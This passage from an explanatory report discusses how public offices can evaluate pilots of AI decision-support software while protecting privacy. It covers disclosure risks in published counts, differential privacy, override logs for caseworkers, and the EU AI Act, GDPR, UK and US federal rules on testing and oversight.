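The deletion date is hard to choose. Dane County's final bail results came four years after its lottery ended, so a two-year limit would have required deleting the data before anyone finished the analysis. But the risk that someone could identify the people in a file grows with time, even if nobody uses the file. The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of identifying people in supposedly anonymous data, so a file that is safe in 2026 may not be safe in 2030. An office can set a date based on its evaluation plan and require a written reason for any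 extension. Statutory retention periods and people's rights to deletion may limit its choice.

### What totals give away

Publishing only totals protects people much better than publishing individual records, but totals can still reveal facts about individuals. The EDPB gives the example of a company that reports that its six engineers earn €550,000 in total. If another report shows that a team of five of these engineers earns €480,000, readers can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

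Many offices therefore hide any count below a threshold such as ten. This often fails if they still publish the other counts and the total. Suppose four branches report 120, 85, 46 and a hidden number of overrides, with a total of 254. A reader can subtract to find that the hidden number is 3. The office has to hide a second branch's count as well, or omit the total, and it has to check earlier publications for figures that someone could use to work out the hidden counts.

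Large counts can reveal information about individuals too. If a report states that the software flagged all 40 applicants from one village, anyone who knows that a neighbour applied can tell that the neighbour was flagged. The only small count in that table is the zero for applicants the software didn't flag.

Hiding small counts may conceal the groups an evaluator most needs to examine. The Toronto researchers' second silent trial included only six obstructed kidneys in girls. Under a threshold of ten, they could not have published that number, and readers would not have known how little evidence there was that the model worked for girls. An independent evaluator should therefore still be able to see the hidden counts inside the organisation's secure system.

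### Adding noise

*Differential privacy* limits what a published figure can reveal about any one person by adding random noise to it. The method guarantees that every possible published result is at most e^*ε* (*ε* is epsilon) times as likely with a person's data as without them, and vice versa. A smaller *ε* gives stronger protection. With an *ε* of 0.5, the limit is about 1.65, so someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a neighbour's case was among the overrides could raise that estimate to at most 62% after seeing the figure.

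The EDPB's draft suggests a related test for whether data relate to a person. It compares what someone could infer from the data with what they could infer from a version that leaves that person out.

For a simple count, the usual method draws the noise from a *Laplace distribution*, which is symmetrical around zero and makes values less likely the further they are from zero. Its scale is the most that one person can change the count, divided by *ε*. If each applicant has one case and *ε* is 0.5, the scale is 1/0.5 = 2. The noise then exceeds *t* in either direction with probability e^(−*t*/2), so it stays within about 6 of zero in 95% of draws.

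For an office with 1,200 overrides, the published figure would usually lie between 1,194 and 1,206, an error of at most half a per cent. For a branch with 12 overrides, it would usually lie between 6 and 18. If two branches had 12 overrides each, their published figures would differ by 6 or more about one time in eight, and a manager might look for a cause that doesn't exist.

The protection weakens with each additional count the office publishes about the same people. If the office publishes ten counts, each with an *ε* of 0.5, the combined *ε* can reach 5, and the limit rises from 1.65 to about 148. To keep the combined *ε* at 0.5, the office would have to add noise of scale 20 to each count, which would make a count of 12 useless. The *ε* values of counts for different branches don't add up if each applicant appears in only one branch. The office also has to avoid republishing the same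 count with fresh noise, because readers could average the noise away.

This calculation protects applicants but not staff. A caseworker who decided 200 cases could change the count of overrides by up to 200, so hiding that caseworker's contribution would require noise of scale 400. Half the time, this noise would change the figure of 1,200 by more than 277. Differential privacy is therefore useful for public statistics about many applicants, but it can't replace access controls on the log. Safety decisions within the pilot should use exact counts.

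### Amsterdam's tests for outsiders

Outsiders can analyse data they never see if the organisation runs their tests for them. Amsterdam did this for the journalists who investigated Smart Check. The city gave Lighthouse Reports its code and documentation in response to a public records request, but European data protection law prevented it from sharing the applicants' records. The journalists designed tests, and the city ran them on its own machines and returned only totals.

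These totals showed how many people the model had flagged correctly and incorrectly, broken down by gender, age, citizenship and parenthood. They covered the training and test data, the pre-pilot and the live pilot, and the model before and after the city reweighted it. They were enough to show that the bias had changed direction, and no applicant's record left the city.

But the journalists had to trust the city's numbers. They acknowledge that the city could have supplied incorrect or fabricated ones, though they saw no sign of this, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports. The city also could not fully reproduce its own earlier analysis. It could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and some figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain. The conclusions were much the same,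 but outsiders had no way to find out why the figures differed.

An office can make this arrangement easier to verify by keeping a fixed copy of the data, recording how it split them, and publishing a hash of the whole file before the tests begin. Any later change to the file would then be detectable. The hash would not prove that the data were correct when the copy was made. To check that, an independent auditor would need to work inside the secure system, compare a sample of records with the original files, and rerun the tests. The office would have to keep the fixed copy until the auditor has finished, which is another reason to plan deletion dates around the evaluation.

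Returned totals still need to be checked. The age breakdowns used the groups under 30, under 40 and under 50, so anyone can get the figures for people in their thirties by subtracting the under-30 figures from the under-40 figures. That group is probably large in a pilot with 1,582 applications, but in a small town it might contain only one person.

### Douglas County's transcripts

In Douglas County, Colorado, researchers received the sensitive records themselves, but only for a limited time. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzes word-for-word transcripts of meetings in which staff decided which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The county filmed 52 meetings. The 41 usable recordings covered 207 reports, and staff could see a risk score from 1 to 20 for some of them.

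The transcripts showed behaviour that an ordinary log would have missed. Staff paid attention to very high and very low scores but mostly ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they often said the tool gave too much weight to a family's past or lacked context. The researchers found only two cases in which staff changed their decision because of a high score.

Under the agreement with the county, the transcripts stay on a secure server at Cornell University. The researchers may not share them and must destroy them when the agreement ends. These terms are sensible for conversations about abused children, many of whom could probably be recognised from the details. But once the transcripts are destroyed, nobody can check how many decisions changed. Eiermann and colleagues categorised the remarks twice, and they have published their analysis code and a description of how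 they did the categorising. Others can therefore examine the method, but they can't repeat it on the same data.

A county that wanted to keep the transcripts confidential and still check how they were categorised could let a second team categorise a random sample on the secure server before the deadline. The second team would need the same confidentiality terms, and more people would see the families' details.

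The recordings also gave staff some anonymity. The researchers could distinguish speakers within one meeting, for instance by their clothes, but couldn't follow them from one meeting to the next. As a result, they couldn't tell whether a few sceptics did most of the arguing, or whether individuals came to trust the score over time.

### Who may see a caseworker's override rate?

A log kept for another purpose can also be used to monitor staff. The EDPB gives the example of a car's service record, which becomes data about the mechanic if the garage uses it to judge the mechanic's productivity. A taxi firm may track its cars to plan better routes, but the same data show when drivers take their breaks. An override log can reveal as much about a caseworker's working day.

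Codes offer little protection from a manager who knows the team. If only one person works Saturdays and C-08 is the only code logged that day, the manager knows who C-08 is. Changing the codes every month would help, but an evaluator needs stable codes to measure whether people's habits change as they use the software. The evaluator can therefore hold the stable codes while managers receive only group results, although even these can expose everyone in the group. In another of the EDPB's examples, a line manager learns that the whole team answered an "anonymous" survey and that nobody gave the company's culture more than 3 out of 5, so the manager knows that every member of the team is critical.

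Managers would gain little from override rates for named staff anyway, since such rates did not distinguish the skilled bail judges from the others. But staff who think their manager is watching their rate may fear standing out, and so accept advice they believe is wrong or record a safe reason instead of the real one. Bail judges facing re-election and Penda Health's clinicians, whose managers compared their red-alert rates, both changed their behaviour under similar pressure. If managers in Allegheny County had treated a high override rate as a problem, staff might have rejected fewer of the faulty tool's scores, and the log would have shown more agreement with the tool.

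Caseworkers could reasonably see their own override rates and their team's average, and the evaluator could see everyone's rates with codes in place of names. Managers would not see named rates, and neither would the supplier, which has an interest in blaming staff for poor results. The office should tell staff these rules before the pilot begins and exclude override rates from decisions about pay and appraisal.

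Complete secrecy would sometimes protect caseworkers who treat applicants unfairly. For example, a caseworker might override advice to pay mainly when the applicant has a foreign name. The evaluator should be able to report such a pattern to someone outside the caseworker's line of management, who can ask the key holder for the name and have the files reviewed. Before anyone draws conclusions about the caseworker, the reviewer should read a sample of the caseworker's files, including cases where the caseworker accepted the advice. A statistical warning alone is not enough, because if an office tests each of 60 caseworkers at the 5% level, about three will look suspicious by chance.

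## What does the law require of such a pilot?

Article 60 of the EU's AI Act permits some tests of AI on real people only if the system's recommendations "can be effectively reversed and disregarded" (*Article 60*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the amended text).

Article 60 applies before a system goes on sale or into service. The *provider*, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed, runs the test alone or with a *deployer*, an organisation that uses it. The system must also be "high-risk". Under Annex III of the Act, this class includes software for decisions on public benefits, credit and health insurance, and some software for police, border authorities and courts. Since July 2026 the article has also covered products listed in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, but existing laws on testing those products still apply.

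A city that builds its own model, as Amsterdam did, is a provider and could use Article 60. If an office instead buys a product already on the market, its pilot legally counts as ordinary use, so the office could not use Article 60 and has the duties of a deployer.

The provider must send a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. The plan describes the test's aims, methods, location, participants, duration and monitoring. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. The Act's definition of the plan mentions neither a comparison group nor a stopping rule, though the Commission has to specify the details separately. Article 60 requires the provider to report serious incidents. If the provider can't reduce the danger immediately, it must suspend or end the test. It is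 also liable for any damage.

Article 60 requires both the provider and the deployer to have the test overseen by qualified people with enough training, capacity and authority. These requirements are similar to the conditions reviewers need for real power to reject recommendations, although the article doesn't specify how much time reviewers should have for each case.

The meaning of "effectively reversed" is less clear. A judge can disregard advice to detain someone but can't undo a detention that has already happened. On a strict reading, Article 60 would therefore forbid live tests on detention or surgery and allow only silent trials. On a lenient reading, a person need only be able to reject or withdraw the recommendation, even if some of the harm is permanent. The wording favours the lenient reading because it refers to the system's output, not the output's consequences. To be safe under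 either reading, a provider can start with decisions whose effects can be undone.

### Consent

Participants must give informed consent before the test. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 61* lists what they must be told first, including the purpose and length of the test, how to ask for a recommendation to be reversed or disregarded, and their right to refuse or withdraw without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 141* explains that this consent is separate from any consent to the use of personal data.

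Consent must be freely given, which is difficult when people depend on the organisation that asks for it. Someone who has applied for welfare may fear that a refusal will look suspicious. Nobody opted out of Amsterdam's pilot. Everyone may have been content, but some people may have overlooked the offer or been afraid to use it.

Law enforcement is exempt from the consent rule where asking would make the test impossible, for example because suspects would learn that the police were looking for them. The test and its outcome must then have no negative effect on the people concerned, and the provider must delete their personal data afterwards. These conditions allow a silent trial, or advice that can only help someone. They seem to exclude a live test in which a score could lead to a search or an arrest.

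The Act doesn't mention silent trials by name. A silent trial on live cases could count as testing "in real-world conditions". The provider would then need everyone's consent, even though the trial affects nobody's case. If it doesn't count, ordinary data protection law still applies. The provider should settle this with the authority before the trial starts.

### What these rules do to the evidence

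A test may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. The limit protects people from indefinite testing, but it leaves little time to measure rare or late harms. The Colorado child-protection trial enrolled families for about 16 months, and its tool predicted placement in foster care within two years.

Suppose an office makes 500 decisions a month, half with advice and half without. After a year, it has 3,000 cases in each group. If 2% of cases normally end badly, the advice would have to cut that rate to about 1.1% for the office to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the office must also follow each case for six months within that year, it can use only the first 1,500 cases in each group, and the rate would have to fall to about 0.8%.

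Article 60 limits the testing but doesn't specify whether later follow-up counts as part of it. An office could argue that the test ends when staff stop seeing the advice, and that collecting outcomes afterwards is a separate use of data. The office would need a legal basis for that use and should describe it in the plan and the consent form. Police who tested without consent could not follow up in this way, because they have to delete the data.

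Asking for consent also changes who is in the test. Imagine that 6,000 of 10,000 applicants agree to take part, and that 4% of their claims contain a serious error, compared with 14% among the 4,000 who refuse. The office would measure an error rate of 4% in the test when the true rate is 8%, so it would misjudge how many flags will be correct after launch. A lottery among the people who agreed would still give a fair comparison, but only for people like them. The office also has to ask for consent before it draws lots, because if it asked only those chosen to receive the advice, it would be comparing volunteers with a group that includes people who would have refused.

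Withdrawals can bias the results of even a well-run lottery. Participants may leave at any time and demand the immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data. Suppose each arm has 1,000 people, the advice has no effect, and 100 people in each arm have bad outcomes. Thirty of those 100 in the advice arm blame the software and have their data deleted, while nobody in the other arm does. The advice arm's records now contain 70 bad outcomes among 970 people, or 7.2%, compared with 10% in the other arm, so the software wrongly appears to have prevented more than a quarter of bad outcomes.

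The office can limit this problem by counting the deletions in each arm without keeping any personal details. It would then know that the true number of bad outcomes with advice was between 70 and 100 out of 1,000, and that a benefit was not certain. Withdrawing consent does not affect "activities already carried out", so the office should be able to keep totals it calculated earlier if nobody can be identified from them.

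### Duties once the system is in use

After the test, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and check how it operates, according to *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision.

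Providers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, as activemind.legal's *Article 19* sets out. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers the same duty. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. An office whose outcomes take two years to arrive has a good argument that the system's purpose requires longer storage. Because each party has to keep only the logs it controls, the contract should state who holds which logs. Otherwise an office may find after a year that its supplier has deleted the only copy.

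A system can comply with Article 12 without keeping a full override log, so the organisation still has to specify the missing fields itself.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, according to the text on activemind.legal. Under Article 26, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk. They must tell people when an Annex III system makes or assists with decisions about them.

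All this gives reviewers the means to correct the software, but it doesn't require anyone to measure whether they do.

### What changed in July 2026

The duties on logs and oversight don't apply yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days earlier through the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Its preamble explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates are now:

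| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Real-world tests and consent (Articles 60 and 61) | 2 August 2026 |
| Logs, oversight and deployers' duties for Annex III systems, such as benefits and credit software | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for high-risk products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

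The new duties otherwise do not apply to older systems until someone significantly changes their design. The relevant date is when the first unit of a model went on the market. A private insurer could therefore buy a model in 2029 that first went on sale in 2027, and the high-risk duties would not apply as long as the design stayed the same.

Until December 2027, the Act's timetable also seems to give organisations a reason to skip the test. A provider that follows Article 60 needs an approved plan and everyone's consent. A provider that puts the same benefits software straight into service does not yet have to meet the Act's duties on logs and oversight, although data protection law and the Act's bans still apply. The rules that classify systems as high-risk are also postponed, so a provider might argue that Article 60 does not bind it yet.

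The regulation also added Article 60a, on products in Section B of Annex I, which include aircraft and, since July, machinery. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text. Member states may allow real-world tests of AI in these products if they first adopt a framework for the tests. The framework must include Article 60's rules on consent, oversight, duration and withdrawal, but it need not include the rule on reversing and disregarding the output. The regulation gives no reason for the omission. A possible reason is that a machine's emergency stop cannot be reversed. Article 60 remains the relevant provision for recommendations about benefits or bail.

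### Sensitive data for finding bias

The new Article 4a matters more for the pilots discussed here. Data protection law specially protects data such as ethnic origin, religion and health, which an office may need to check whether its software treats groups differently. The AI Act used to let only providers of high-risk systems use such data to look for bias. Article 4a extends this to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems, where strictly necessary to detect or correct a bias that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. It doesn't oblige deployers to carry out these checks.

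The office must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also pseudonymise or otherwise protect the sensitive data, restrict and document access, and record why it needed the data. Nationality and gender are not on the GDPR's list of specially protected data, so Amsterdam could have made its main comparisons without Article 4a, but it would have needed the article to compare ethnic or religious groups.

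Two of the conditions could hinder an evaluator. One bars any other party from receiving or accessing the data, which makes it difficult to bring in an independent auditor. Running tests on outsiders' behalf, as Amsterdam did for Lighthouse Reports, would fit this rule more easily.

The office must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. If an office deletes the data after the first encouraging test, it cannot detect a bias that reverses in live use, as Amsterdam's did. Offices should therefore specify in advance that a bias counts as corrected only if the result persists in live use.

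### When a rejectable recommendation is still an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented.

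Article 22 still applies to a decision if staff can reject the system's recommendation but routinely approve it. Europe's data protection authorities said in 2018, in guidelines that the EDPB later endorsed, that a token human gesture is not enough to avoid the rule. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

The CJEU went further on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that someone will repay a debt and sells this score to lenders. A rejected loan applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA explained the method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company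 would have to explain the refusal properly, because the lender doesn't know how the score works and the agency would claim it had made no decision.

The court set no percentage for "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. In a pilot, though, a high acceptance rate can also mean that staff independently agree with the advice. Suppose caseworkers investigate 90 of every 100 applicants whom the software flags. The flag makes little difference if they also investigate 85 of every 100 such applicants when it is hidden, but it largely determines whether they investigate if that number falls to 20. A comparison group could therefore give an office legal evidence as well as a measure of benefit, although no court has to accept this test.

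The ruling concerned a score that one company sold to another. If an office calculates the score itself, the main question is still whether its staff make a real decision. Nobody acts on the score during a silent trial, so Article 22 should not apply, but the GDPR's other rules still apply.

The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 so that it is no longer a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text among member states dropped that change. The member states announced their agreed position in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but the existing article still applies until they reach a deal with the European Parliament.

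### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. In judging this, an organisation must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The government can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

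EU and UK law differ more in the consequences of a solely automated decision than in how they define one. In the EU, an office that finds its reviewers are only rubber-stamping needs one of the three grounds in Article 22, or its decisions are unlawful. In the UK, it can usually continue under any ordinary legal basis for using the data except the new "recognised legitimate interests", but it must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and give them access to human intervention. The UK keeps stricter limits, similar to its old ones, for decisions that use specially protected data such as health records.

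This gives British organisations more freedom to automate, but it moves much of the protection to after a decision has been made. A family whose benefit has stopped can ask for a human review, but the review may come too late to prevent an eviction. UK courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but don't have to follow it, because the CJEU gave it after the UK had left the EU's legal system.

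### American federal agencies

The main US federal rules for such pilots are White House instructions to government agencies. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in April 2025, defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Software can meet this definition even if a person reviews its recommendations.

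Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it under conditions that reflect expected real-world use and assess its likely effects. It must then monitor the system for harm and changes in performance, train the people who operate it, and ensure suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. People affected by a decision should be able to have a human review it and to appeal. Agencies had a year to adopt these practices and were to stop using systems that did not comply, unless they had a waiver. In December 2025, OMB's memorandum M-26-04 added conditions for buying large language models but did not replace these rules.

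Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies and tracks them. Where possible, the agency should still follow the practices, notify people and let them choose whether to take part. Medicare's WISeR pilot covers six states for six years, so it would be hard to describe as limited.

The EU adds conditions for a test, whereas the American memorandum relaxes the usual ones. The American exemption makes it easier to try software on a small scale before doing a full assessment. But an agency that used it to skip testing and monitoring would learn little from the pilot, and the people in the pilot would have less protection than people affected by the finished system.

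M-25-21 binds only federal agencies. The courts in Wisconsin and Utah and the child-protection agency in Colorado are subject to state and local rules, so the memo would not have covered their trials.
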